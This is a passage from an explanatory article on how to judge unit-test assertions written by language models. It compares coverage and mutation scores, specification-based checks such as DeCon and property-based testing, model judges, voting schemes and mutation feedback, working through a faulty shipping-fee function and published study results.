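| Raw mutation score | Pooled | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53* | 0.60 |
| Normalised mutation score | Average | 0.49* | 0.35* | 0.39* | 0.53* |
| Normalised mutation score | Pooled | −0.08* | 0.19* | −0.19* | −0.09* |

(Modified condition coverage requires tests for every combination of the true-or-false conditions in a decision.)

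Average branch coverage and the average raw mutation score were the best predictors of fault detection. With all tests included, τ was 0.76 for both, so the setting with the higher score also detected more faults in about 88% of pairs. Statement coverage was less reliable, especially in small suites.

Coverage also correlated with the raw mutation score across models. With all tests included, r was 0.82 for average branch coverage and 0.68 for average statement coverage. With ten tests per suite, the values were 0.78 and 0.63, but with three tests neither correlation was significant.

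Fixing the suite size made much less difference than in the earlier studies. The number of tests barely correlated with the mutation score (r = 0.03 for all models mixed and 0.19 across models). Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model writes more tests for a function that needs more, whereas the earlier researchers enlarged suites by adding random tests from a whole project.

With only 13 data points, these correlations are imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.59 to 0.96 for average branch coverage and 0.10 to 0.87 for average statement coverage. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, since two models appear twice.

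A high score may also reflect a model's general ability. A stronger model might reach more branches and write better assertions, in which case branch coverage would help a developer choose between models. But pushing one model to cover more branches would not necessarily improve its assertions. The study did not select tests for coverage at any step, so its results may not apply to tools that do so.

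The weak correlations within models were measured across draws that differed mainly in which functions they included, because each model wrote only one suite for each version of a function. The study therefore did not test whether a developer with two suites for the same function should prefer the one with higher coverage.

### Why the scores fail on faulty code

One of the Defects4J faults is in a function that compares two pieces of text. The function should return true if they contain the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types, but the faulty version returns false for "abc" stored as two different types. When a model was given the corrected code, it wrote a test asserting that the result was true, but when it was given the faulty code, its test asserted false. Running more of the faulty function would not have corrected that expected value.

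A mutation score is meaningful only for tests that pass on the original program. Before measuring the score, the tester has to remove any test that reveals an existing fault, so finding that fault cannot raise the score.

The score can even reward a suite for protecting the fault. Take the faulty version of `fee`, with `total > 100`, and these four tests, all of which pass on it:

- `fee(50, False) == 5`
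- `fee(50, True) == 0`
- `fee(150, False) == 0`
- `fee(100, False) == 5`

The last expected value is wrong. One possible mutant changes `total > 100` to `total >= 100`, which corrects the function. The incorrect assertion fails on this mutant and so kills it. The suite can therefore reach a mutation score of 100% partly by rejecting the correct program.

### The case for keeping coverage

Coverage is easy to measure, and a low score is reliable evidence of untested code. If no test runs the first `rate = 0` in `fee`, the developer knows that no test checks free shipping for members. This is true however the model wrote its tests and whether or not their assertions are correct.

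The objection about suite size also matters less in everyday work than in an experiment. A developer usually has one suite and wants to know where to add tests, and adding them makes the suite larger. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), therefore compared suites across many open-source projects instead of comparing many suites for one program. Statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than block, branch or path coverage. Adding suite size did not improve their prediction, but Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that this result is hard to interpret because size and coverage are so strongly correlated.

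Some evidence also comes from real development. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one large system and a strong one in another. Projects with more coverage relative to their complexity tended to have fewer bugs after release. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Test suite effectiveness metric evaluation* that results in this field often conflict.

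For tests written by language models, the best argument for using branch coverage is that its average predicted fault detection across models as well as the raw mutation score did. Measuring coverage takes one run of the tests, while mutation testing reruns tests for many mutants. A team comparing several models on regression tests for trusted code could reasonably start with branch coverage and save mutation testing for the best candidates.

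### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Useful measure | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find code that no test runs | Statement or branch coverage | Whether the tests check the results |
| Choose a model to write regression tests for trusted code | Average branch coverage or raw mutation score | Whether a small difference between models is real |
| Judge one regression suite for trusted code | Raw mutation score, with a look at the surviving mutants | Whether the mutants resemble future mistakes |
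| Find results that no assertion checks | Checked coverage | Whether the assertions are exact or correct |
| Find faults already in the code | Share of known faults that the model's tests detect when it sees only the faulty code | Whether the model will do as well on new faults |
| Decide whether the assertions are correct | Comparison with the intended behaviour | Whether correct assertions are strong enough to catch faults |

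## Checking assertions against a specification

Bhatia and colleagues, who raised the concern about ChatGPT's assertions in 2023, suggested generating assertions from the "actual semantics of the code". This could mean what the code does or what its programmers want it to do.

### Two readings of the proposal

On one reading, a tool works out what the code returns and uses that as the expected value. The easiest way is to run the code. EvoSuite, a Java test generator that predates language models, does this and turns the observed values into assertions. A tool could also get the same values by analysing every path through the code without running it.

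Such assertions always match the implementation, which suits regression testing. But if `fee` contains the faulty condition `total > 100`, even a perfect analysis of the code would give 5 as the expected value of `fee(100, False)`.

On the other reading, the expected value comes from a specification, here the shop's rule, which gives 0. Only this method can expose an existing fault, because it alone allows the expected value to contradict the code. However, a failing test may mean that the code is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that the model misread the specification.

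Mughal and Bilal, who sort oracles by what justifies their verdicts, applied seven categories to 83 studies of oracles that involve language models:

| Source of the verdict | What would justify the expected value of `fee(100, False)` | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The shop's written rule | 35 |
| Current code or its existing tests | The function returns it now | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | The model expects shops to charge it | 17 |
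| A person's criteria for this judgement | Someone at the shop says so | 7 |
| Separate implementation | Another program returns it | 5 |
| Earlier version | The last release returned it | 2 |
| Crashes or malformed output | Nothing, as long as the function does not crash | 0 |

About half of the studies (42) used no specification. Of the 35 that relied mainly on one, 23 used ordinary prose such as documentation, 7 used structured rules and 5 used formal logic. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone can trust a verdict, but they describe this as a conceptual claim, not a measured result. They also note that a defective specification can be less reliable than a well-tested reference implementation.

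### Names and comments

The least formal specification is the names in the code. The function name `fee` and the parameters `total` and `member` suggest a charge that depends on the order and the customer. A model might guess that members pay less, but it could not learn the price of 5 or the threshold of 100 from the names.

A comment can be detailed enough to reveal a mismatch with the code. In jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages, a method was documented as making a deep copy of a list of permitted page elements, so that later changes to the original would not affect the copy. The method actually reused parts of the original, so changing one list also changed the other.

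In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and StarCoder on 36 real bugs, including this one. For each bug, they took a test that exposed it, removed the assertions and asked the models to write new ones. They counted each test that revealed the fault as a success.

| What the models saw | Compiled | Succeeded | Succeeded, of those that compiled |
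|---|---|---|---|
| The test's set-up and call | 49% | 41% | 83% |
| Also the faulty method | 59% | 40% | 68% |
| Also the whole faulty class | 76% | 54% | 70% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that the surrounding class mainly helped the models write code that compiled. It doesn't show that the extra names and comments helped them judge the right answer, though the comparison is imperfect because different tests compiled in each row.

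When the prompt included the whole class, 71% of the models' tests failed on the faulty code. About a quarter of those also failed on the corrected code, so they were false alarms. The task was easier than ordinary testing because the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger the bug.

### Documentation

Documentation can state the rule that a name only suggests. For `fee`, two sentences would be enough: "Shipping costs 5. It is free for members and for orders of 100 or more."

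In *TOGLL*, Hossain and Dwyer (2024) measured how much documentation helps. They trained seven small models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, to supply the missing assertion in tests from 110 Java projects. They gave the models different combinations of the test's set-up and call, and the method's documentation, signature (name and types) and full code.

About 60% of the methods had no documentation, which made it look less useful than it was. Hossain, Taylor and Dwyer (2024), in *Doc2OracLL*, repeated the experiment with ten models, using only the 55,575 samples that had documentation. These are the average shares of assertions that exactly matched the original:

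| What the models saw besides the set-up and call | TOGLL, no documentation | TOGLL, with documentation | Doc2OracLL, no documentation | Doc2OracLL, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.4% | 64.4% | 58.0% | 78.1% |
| Signature | 75% | 75% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Full code | 77% | 76.5% | 79.9% | 80.8% |

Documentation helped a lot when the models had nothing else, but very little once they had the signature. On its own, it was almost as useful as the full code.

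However, this score does not measure whether the assertions matched the intended behaviour. EvoSuite had generated the original assertions by running the code, so a model that followed the documentation where a method was faulty would have scored worse. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* makes a similar criticism of TOGLL, whose evaluation did not assess whether the assertions matched the developer's intent.

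Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by testing assertions from three of their models on real bugs, using the faulty and corrected programs in Defects4J. On average, the models detected 66 bugs when given documentation, 64 when given the code, 67 with both and 60 with neither. Documentation could therefore replace the code, but the models detected most of these bugs from the test's set-up and call alone.

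An example from the Java date library Joda-Time shows how documentation can help. According to the documentation, a method should give an error for an unknown time zone, but the faulty code returned an empty value. An assertion generated from the code checked for the empty value, while one generated from the documentation checked for the error.

Hiding the code can also reduce the number of bugs detected. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier method in which GPT-4 wrote ten postconditions for each Java method. It detected 47 bugs when given the documentation and the faulty code, but only 35 when given the documentation alone.

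The most useful parts of the documentation were the general description and the statement of what the method returns. Removing both lowered the share of matching assertions from 78.4% to 54.1%. Removing the list of possible errors made almost no difference.

### Written requirements

A requirement describes what the people who commissioned a program want, usually without mentioning the code. The ten requirements in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, published in July 2026, cover bugs in the text-handling part of Defects4J. Ma and Eisty wrote each one from the difference between the faulty and corrected code, and deliberately left some ambiguity. The five models received the requirements and the method signatures, but no code or examples.

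| Model | Agreement with the requirement | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

For four of the five models, agreement with the requirement was only two to three points higher, partly because the program's output usually matched the requirement. The researchers' own oracle matched the program 95.8% of the time.

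Results varied much more between bugs. Every model was perfect on a rule about time zones, but all of them struggled with one that chose a number format by counting digits. The researchers wrote each requirement after seeing the fix, so it covered the behaviour that had gone wrong, which a real requirement might not.

A much larger study had less encouraging results. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 faulty Python programs written by five models, choosing faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered. They then hid the faulty code and had a model use the task description to write new assertions for inputs known to trigger the fault.

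In test suites selected for their mutation score, the average share of faults detected rose from about 2% to 8%. The best result was 28.6%, for GPT-5-mini's faults on the BigCodeBench benchmark, although the original suites had triggered 77% of those faults. In most cases, then, an input that triggered the fault and a written description still did not produce an assertion that caught it.

It is puzzling that the detection rates did not change in suites selected for statement or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues explain that only the assertions had changed, but fault detection depends on the assertions, so one would expect some improvement in these suites too. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain.

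### Examples from a user, and DeCon

A user can also specify a function with a few examples of inputs and correct results. These examples cannot directly check an assertion about a different input. DeCon, the method described by Yu, uses them to check general statements, which can then check the assertions. It has three steps:

1. A model reads the function's signature and description and writes candidate postconditions.
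2. DeCon tests each postcondition on the user's examples and discards any that an example violates.
3. DeCon tests each generated assertion on the remaining postconditions and rejects it if it violates any of them.

Suppose the shop supplies two examples, `fee(50, False)` returning 5 and `fee(120, False)` returning 0. A model then proposes four postconditions:

| Postcondition | First example | Second example | Outcome |
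|---|---|---|---|
| If `total >= 100`, the result is 0 | holds | holds | kept |
| The result is 0 or 5 | holds | holds | kept |
| If `total > 50`, the result is 0 | holds | holds | kept, although it is wrong |
| Only members get a result of 0 | holds | violated | discarded |

DeCon then applies the three that are left to the generated assertions:

| Assertion | Correct? | `total >= 100` gives 0 | Result is 0 or 5 | `total > 50` gives 0 |
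|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(100, False) == 5` | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| `fee(20, False) == 0` | no | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `fee(80, False) == 5` | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The first postcondition rejects `fee(100, False) == 5` without running `fee`, so it doesn't matter whether the code is faulty. DeCon accepts the incorrect assertion `fee(20, False) == 0` because 0 is a possible fee and no postcondition covers small orders by non-members. The third assertion is correct, but DeCon rejects it because of the wrong postcondition. A third example, `fee(80, False)` returning 5, would have removed that postcondition.

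Yu tested DeCon on HumanEval, whose problem descriptions contain about three examples each. The assertions came from four older models. Before any checks, 62.4% of them were unusable: 54.1% had a wrong expected result and 8.3% did not run. After removing duplicates and assertions that did not run, Yu applied postconditions written by GPT-4:

| Model that wrote the assertions | Correct before DeCon | Correct after DeCon | Incorrect assertions rejected | Correct assertions rejected |
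|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 19.5% | 48.1% | 76% | 9.6% |
| CodeGen | 33.7% | 61.8% | 71% | 6.8% |
| Codex | 50.5% | 71.4% | 61% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.4% | 80.5% | 67% | 3.8% |

With postconditions written by GPT-3.5, DeCon rejected 59% to 76% of the incorrect assertions. On average, 64% of the assertions it accepted were correct, a figure the paper mistakenly reports as the overall detection rate. DeCon also rejected an average of 6.5% of correct assertions with GPT-4's postconditions and 9.7% with GPT-3.5's.

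Of every 100 assertions GPT-3.5 writes, 58 are correct and 42 are incorrect. DeCon would accept about 56 of the correct ones and 14 of the incorrect ones. This is a clear improvement, but one in five of the accepted assertions would still be wrong.

DeCon needed the examples to filter out wrong postconditions. GPT-4 wrote 275 distinct postconditions that were wrong, about 41% of its total, and filtering with the examples removed 194 of them. Without this filtering, DeCon would have rejected 37% of GPT-3.5's correct assertions instead of 3.8%. Just including the examples in the prompt for assertions barely changed how many assertions were wrong.

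The examples were also effective as tests. They exposed 152 of the 164 faults in a version of HumanEval with one fault in each program, as many as GPT-3.5's assertions did after filtering with GPT-4's postconditions. The assertions were still useful, since DeCon caught 10 of the 12 faults that the examples missed. But a developer with time for only one improvement could start by writing three good examples.

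### Properties

A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input. A postcondition is a property of a single call. A metamorphic property relates the results of two or more calls whose inputs differ in a known way. Two metamorphic properties of `fee` are:

- A member never pays more than a non-member with the same total.
- Increasing the total never increases the fee.

Neither property specifies a price, so a tester can check them without knowing any expected value. The first detects the mutant with `if not member`, which charges members but not other customers. The second detects the mutant with `total < 100`, which gives free shipping to small orders and charges for large ones.

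Both properties are weak, however, because they also hold for the faulty version with `total > 100` and for a version that charges 6 instead of 5. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. A sorting function that loses some of the items can still satisfy the property that its output is in order. A second property, that the output contains the same items as the input, would catch that fault.

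Oracles written by models are often weak. In Mughal and Bilal's review, 38 of the 83 studies reported weak or missing assertions, while 11 reported assertions so strict that they rejected correct behaviour.

A property-based test checks a property on many generated inputs. If pre(x) means that x is a valid input and P is the property, the test looks for an exception to

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)).$$

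The choice of inputs still matters. The property "if `total >= 100`, the result is 0" can detect the fault in `total > 100`, but only if the test tries a non-member's order of exactly 100. Suppose it draws 100 orders at random, with whole-number totals from 0 to 200 and an even chance of membership. Only one of the 402 possible orders exposes the fault, so the chance of finding it is

$$1 - \left(\frac{401}{402}\right)^{100} \approx 22\%.$$

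A test that always includes values around the threshold would find it every time.

Naziri and colleagues evaluated two tools that use language models to write property-based tests for ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. The better tool, Agentic-PBT, directs a coding agent to look for explicitly stated properties of the program, then write and run tests for them.

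Agentic-PBT can keep a failing test that reveals a fault, unlike the coverage-driven tools that keep only passing tests. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure is repeatable, whether real users of the code could supply the failing input, and whether the program is supposed to satisfy the property. If the agent decides that the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test. Otherwise, it reports a bug.

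For 78% of the tests, the documentation stated the property being checked. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet responded to the rest. This is strong evidence that models can use documentation to find faults in mature software.

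Agentic-PBT achieved this success even though it reached only 73% to 85% of the branch coverage of the best specialised tool on the compilers and PostgreSQL. It also found only 4 crashes, while MetaMut, a specialised compiler tester, found 23. But most of the bugs that Agentic-PBT found in the study were wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes cannot detect.

The 65 confirmed bugs do not show how often the agent raises a false alarm. In an earlier evaluation on 100 Python packages, Agentic-PBT reported 984 likely bugs. Its developers examined 50 of the more promising reports and judged 28 to be real.

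*PBT-Bench* (2026) measures how many known faults such tests find. It contains 100 problems from 40 Python libraries. The libraries' own tests miss these faults, but tests of properties described in the documentation can expose them. The best agent found 83% of the faults. Telling agents to write property-based tests changed their detection rates by −8 to +42 percentage points, so the method does not help every model. The benchmark guarantees that the documentation contains the information needed to find the faults, but real projects offer no such guarantee.

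### Formal contracts

A formal contract states a function's valid inputs and required results precisely enough for a computer to analyze them. The contract for `fee` requires the total to be at least 0. The result must be 0 if the customer is a member or the total is at least 100, and 5 otherwise.

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can compare this contract with the code. The faulty version charges 5 when the customer is not a member and the total is at most 100. The contract requires 0 when the total is at least 100. The two conflict if

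$$\text{member} = \text{False}, \quad \text{total} \le 100, \quad \text{total} \ge 100.$$

The only solution is a non-member's order of exactly 100. The solver finds it directly, whereas the random test had a 22% chance of finding it. For the correct version of the code, the second condition becomes total < 100 and there is no solution, which proves that the code satisfies the contract for every valid order.

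The same method can check an assertion without using the code. The solver looks for a result that satisfies both the contract and `fee(100, False) == 5`. There isn't one, because the contract requires 0, so the assertion is incorrect. If the contract allowed either 0 or 5, the assertion would pass this check.

A proof shows only that the code satisfies the contract, which may itself be wrong. If a model misreads the shop's rule and writes "more than 100" in the contract, the solver will prove that the faulty code is correct and reject the correct assertion `fee(100, False) == 0`. Someone still has to compare the contract with the rule, and programmers in a study by Kaufman and colleagues recognised incorrect postconditions only about half the time.

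There is much less evidence about checking generated tests against formal contracts than against documentation. Only five studies in Mughal and Bilal's review relied mainly on a formal specification. The review excluded work that used contracts only in proofs, without running them as tests, so it does not measure how well such proofs work.

### When the specification is missing, ambiguous or written by a model

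The most practical objection is that reliable specifications, contracts and reference implementations are uncommon in many real projects, as Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) point out in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*. In TOGLL's data, most methods had no documentation.

A partial specification can still be useful. DeCon needed only about three examples per function, and the metamorphic properties of `fee` can be written without knowing any prices. But someone has to understand the intended behavior well enough to supply the examples or properties, which is easy for a shipping charge but may be hard for an old scientific program whose developers have left.

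A written specification may also be too vague to settle the cases that matter. "Free shipping over 100" may be meant to exclude orders of exactly 100, or it may be meant to include them and be carelessly worded. A model that writes an assertion for `fee(100, False)` will use one of these meanings, and the assertion will not show that the other was possible.

The available evidence doesn't show how much ambiguity in a requirement harms accuracy. Ma and Eisty had ChatGPT rate the ambiguity of their ten requirements and found no clear relationship with the models' accuracy. The easiest requirement had one of the highest ambiguity ratings. But with only ten bugs, even their strongest correlation for ambiguity, −0.36, is compatible with a true value from about −0.8 to 0.35.

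In Doc2OracLL, vague documentation seemed to cause mistakes. Hossain and colleagues examined 144 cases in which adding documentation had turned a matching assertion into an incorrect one. The documentation was vague or incomplete in 56% of these cases and irrelevant in another 15%. Some of it was little more than the placeholder "DOCUMENT ME!".

They suggest giving the documentation and the code to a model in separate prompts and comparing the assertions it writes. If one assertion expects 0 for `fee(100, False)` and the other expects 5, a developer can ask the shop which is right. This also helps when the documentation is out of date, because the tool reports a disagreement instead of marking the code as wrong.

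Finally, the same model may write both the specification and the assertions. Mughal and Bilal still count a model's written description as a specification because people can inspect it. This makes mistakes easier to find, but the description may still be wrong.

The risk is greatest when the model writes the description from the code. In Doc2OracLL, documentation that GPT-3.5 wrote from the code raised the share of matching assertions from 58.0% to 67.8%, but the score measured agreement with the code. If the model described the faulty `fee`, it would write that orders over 100 have no fee, and an assertion based on that description would require a fee of 5 on an order of exactly 100.

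Even without seeing the code, a model may misread a rule the same way in both the assertion and the postcondition. DeCon's results hint at this. When GPT-4 wrote the postconditions instead of GPT-3.5, DeCon caught 6 percentage points more of the incorrect assertions written by GPT-3.5, but less than 3 points more of those written by the other three models. Yu did not design the experiment to test this, and other differences between the models could explain the result. A developer can reduce the risk by having a different model write the postconditions and having a person who knows the rule provide the examples used to filter them.

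## Checks that need no written specification

Many functions have no documentation, worked examples or second implementation to check an assertion against. A team can still ask a language model to judge each assertion, compare several models' answers, use mutants to find weak assertions, or have a person review the tests.

If the code is correct and deterministic, running the tests exposes every incorrect assertion. The other checks for incorrect assertions therefore matter only when the code may be faulty, but then a model that reads the code may copy the fault.

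### Asking a model to judge each assertion

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis measured how faulty code affects a model's judgement. They took tests that EvoSuite generated for 24 Java repositories and treated the repositories' code and the tests' assertions as correct. They inserted small faults into the code and collected incorrect assertions written by a model. This gave them four combinations of correct or faulty code with correct or incorrect assertions, and up to 1,000 examples of each.

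Four models gave a one-word verdict on each assertion. These are the shares of right verdicts when the prompt included the whole class and the method's documentation:

| Model | Correct assertion, correct code | Correct assertion, faulty code | Incorrect assertion, correct code | Incorrect assertion, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% | 81.1% | 96.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% | 62.5% | 84.3% |
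| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 46.6% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% | 48.4% | 77.0% |

Developers most want to keep correct assertions when the code is faulty, because those assertions reveal the fault. Every model accepted correct assertions less often on faulty code than on correct code, with a drop of 6 to 16 percentage points across the study's three prompts. One model rejected a correct assertion because the method was "expected to return -2", a value the model had taken from the code.

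The high figures in the last column don't show that a model would reject `fee(100, False) == 5` when the code also returns 5. The faults and the incorrect assertions came from separate sources, so probably few of the assertions expected the value that the faulty code returned. DeepSeek V3 also rejected nearly half of the correct assertions even when the code was correct, so part of its success with incorrect ones came from rejecting assertions too often.

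A newer reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, was more accurate, but its judgments depended just as much on whether the code was correct. It accepted 80.83% to 92.45% of the correct assertions when the code was correct, depending on the prompt, and 61.76% to 65.39% when the code was faulty. The prompt that included the whole class gave the highest acceptance rate on correct code and also the largest drop on faulty code, 27 points. The researchers did not report GPT-5-mini's accuracy on incorrect assertions.

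Changing the instructions had little effect. GPT-4o mini still based most of its verdicts on the code when the researchers warned it that the code might contain bugs and when, in a separate trial, they had it summarise the method before judging.

Descriptive names helped more. The researchers replaced the names of tests and variables in 1,000 developer-written tests with labels such as `test0` and `var0`. With the whole class in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. The largest drops for the other three models ranged from 6.6 to 15.3 points. A name such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` shows what the developer intended. But if a model wrote the test from faulty code, the name may repeat the fault. For example, the name `test_order_of_100_pays_shipping` would make `fee(100, False) == 5` look right.

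Judges can also mark assertions as incorrect when they are only weak. When the researchers asked a model why it had rejected some correct assertions, its explanations often described them as true but too vague. A prompt should therefore include separate questions about whether the assertion is true and whether it would fail if the function returned something else.

The four older models were usually better at writing an assertion than at judging one. On correct code, with the whole class in the prompt, 77.0% of GPT-4o mini's own assertions passed, but only 63.4% of its verdicts were right. The gaps for the other three models were 5 to 9 points. The comparison is rough, since a model that writes an assertion can choose something easy to check. When the researchers also counted verdicts on faulty code, Codestral was slightly better at judging than at writing with all three prompts, and so was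 GPT-3.5 Turbo with two of them. Still, a team could ask the model what `fee(100, False)` should return, without showing it the existing assertion, and compare its answer with the value in that assertion.

### Sorting the tests that fail

A judge is more useful for sorting failing tests. In the earlier SciPy example, a developer had to investigate about 60 wrong tests for each one that revealed a fault. A judge with DeepSeek V3's accuracy in the table would reduce that to about 28, but it would also discard three in five of the fault-revealing tests.

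Meta uses this kind of sorting. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose tests are meant to fail on a proposed code change if the change has a bug. In an analysis of 22,126 tests, methods that took the change into account produced four times as many candidate catches as ordinary regression tests. Fixed rules and language-model judges then filtered out likely false alarms, which cut human review by 70%.

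The verdicts also partly agreed with the engineers' decisions. The filters found significantly more false alarms among changes that engineers accepted, and more real catches among those they rejected. However, the 70% figure measures the work saved, not how many real faults the filters discarded.

### Agreement among several answers

A team can also ask for the expected value several times and keep the most common answer. This targets incorrect assertions, and it works well if the mistakes are independent. If each of three voters is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that most of them are wrong is

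$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For *p* = 20%, this is 10.4%, about half the error rate of a single voter.

Now suppose a fault in the code affects the result of one call in ten, and every voter reads the code and copies that result. For `fee(100, False)`, they would all answer 5. Their errors on the other calls are still independent.

| Number of voters | Error rate with independent errors | Error rate when all copy a fault on 10% of calls |
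|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 10% |

Adding voters removes scattered mistakes but not mistakes that all the voters share. These shared mistakes are also the hardest to notice, because the vote is unanimous.

CANDOR, a system of cooperating models for Java, shows what agreement can add when the voters have a source other than the code. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Consensus*, first have a model write tests from the code. Three reasoning models, called panellists, then separately check each assertion against a written description of the function. Another model, the curator, reads their arguments and chooses the final value. These are the shares of correct assertions on short programming problems:

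| Who decides | HumanEvalJava | LeetCode, medium | LeetCode, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panellist | 82.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% |
| Majority of three panellists | 89.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| Curator, after reading all three | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

Most of the gain came from combining three opinions, and the curator added only one or two points. But the panellists' errors were not fully independent. On HumanEvalJava, the majority vote reduced the error rate from 17.6% to 10.4%, but it would have reduced it to about 8% if the errors had been independent.

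The written description protects CANDOR from faulty code. In one example, a function should square some numbers in a list, cube others and return the sum, but the faulty code never cubed any. For the list 1 to 5, the model that wrote the test gave 27 as the expected result, and a second model that checked the test against the code did not flag it. The panel worked from the description and corrected the value to 147. With only the code to read, three panellists could all have returned 27.

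A shared description can cause the same problem as shared code. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) criticise CANDOR because its panellists all interpret the same text under nearly identical instructions. In their experiments, CANDOR raised the share of HumanEval tasks that GPT-4.1 mini got fully right from 27% to 56%. With a smaller open model, though, it reduced the share of correct expected values from 46% to 19%, so a panel can do worse than a single direct answer.

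The Nexus system gives four models different roles, such as looking for edge cases. A model then writes a new implementation from the description, and Nexus runs the assertions against it. This adds evidence from execution, but Nexus revises any assertion that fails, so a mistake in the new implementation can spread to the tests.

AssertMate is closer to what a team with no description could use. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation*, start with a method and a test that lacks its assertion. Their system works in four steps:

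1. A program analyses the code to choose what to check, such as the returned value or a property of an object.
2. Three agents predict the expected value. One completes the test as ordinary code, one imitates a similar test from elsewhere, and one reasons step by step.
3. Each agent answers five times, and the system keeps the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability.
4. If the agents disagree, a judge compares their answers and picks one.

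Wang and colleagues tested the system on 112 real Java bugs, using inputs known to trigger them:

| Way of choosing the assertion | Assertions that passed | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 46.6% | 41.1% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 37.5% |
| Debate between the agents | 53.3% | 45.5% |
| Judge | 60.1% | 46.3% |

Voting did worse than the best agent alone. It discarded the right answer for 14 bugs that only one agent had detected, probably because each agent's assertions passed less than half the time, so the correct answer was often in the minority. Voting helps when each voter is usually right, as in CANDOR, whose panellists were right more than 80% of the time. AssertMate's judge also made mistakes, but it replaced a failing assertion from the best single agent with a passing one 129 times, and a passing one with a failing one 40 times.

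The program analysis seems to matter more than the number of agents. Without it, only 10.3% of AssertMate's assertions passed, and they detected no bugs. When the researchers added the analysis to ChatAssert, an existing tool with a single prompting strategy, it detected 48.2% of the bugs, slightly more than AssertMate. ChatAssert used a different model, so this isn't a clean comparison. But AssertMate also used 3.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the original ChatAssert. It therefore makes sense for a team to decide what each test should check before adding more agents.

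### Feeding surviving mutants back to the model

Mutation feedback helps fix weak assertions. A tool finds mutants that the current tests do not kill and prompts the model for a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. For the correct `fee`, the weak assertion `fee(100, True) != 5` still passes when the second `rate = 0` becomes `rate = 1`. A model shown this mutant could replace the assertion with `fee(100, True) == 0`. The mutant `if not member` would lead it to test members with small orders.

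*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that applies mutation testing to particular kinds of fault. One model took a description of an earlier privacy bug and inserted similar faults into other code to create mutants. A second model removed mutants it classified as equivalent to the original, and a third wrote tests to kill the rest. ACH covered 10,795 classes and produced 571 tests that caught faults the existing tests had missed. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a coverage-driven tool would have discarded them.

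The check for equivalent mutants sometimes failed because the first model had added a comment describing a bug without changing any code, and the second model treated the comment as true. Removing such comments increased the system's detection rate for equivalent mutants from 69% to 96%.

GEM uses mutation feedback on any function, not just those related to a known concern. Celik and Mahmoud, in *GEM*, let a model repair its tests up to three times, then showed it up to ten surviving mutants and asked once for stronger tests. These are the results for 300 Python functions:

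| Model | Functions with working tests | Mutation score before | Mutation score after | Branch coverage before | Branch coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 79.7% | 73.3% | 81.9% | 84.5% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3% | 79.4% | 84.2% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 28.3% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7% | 70.9% | 78.5% | 88.3% | 89.8% |

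One round of feedback raised the mutation score by 5 to 9 points, but by only about 1 point or less on easier Java problems, where the score was already near 90%, and not at all on C++ problems. Another system, described in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), used repeated feedback to reach scores of about 89% on two sets of Java problems. GEM uses the same process to generate the mutants it shows the model and the mutants it uses for scoring, so its gains may partly come from fitting the tests to that kind of mutant. Celik and Mahmoud recommend checking the gains on real faults or on mutants that the model has not seen.

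ACH and GEM treat the current code as correct. ACH's prompt describes the original class as correct, and Celik and Mahmoud acknowledge that GEM uses no independent specification. An expected value that matches the output of faulty code therefore passes every check.

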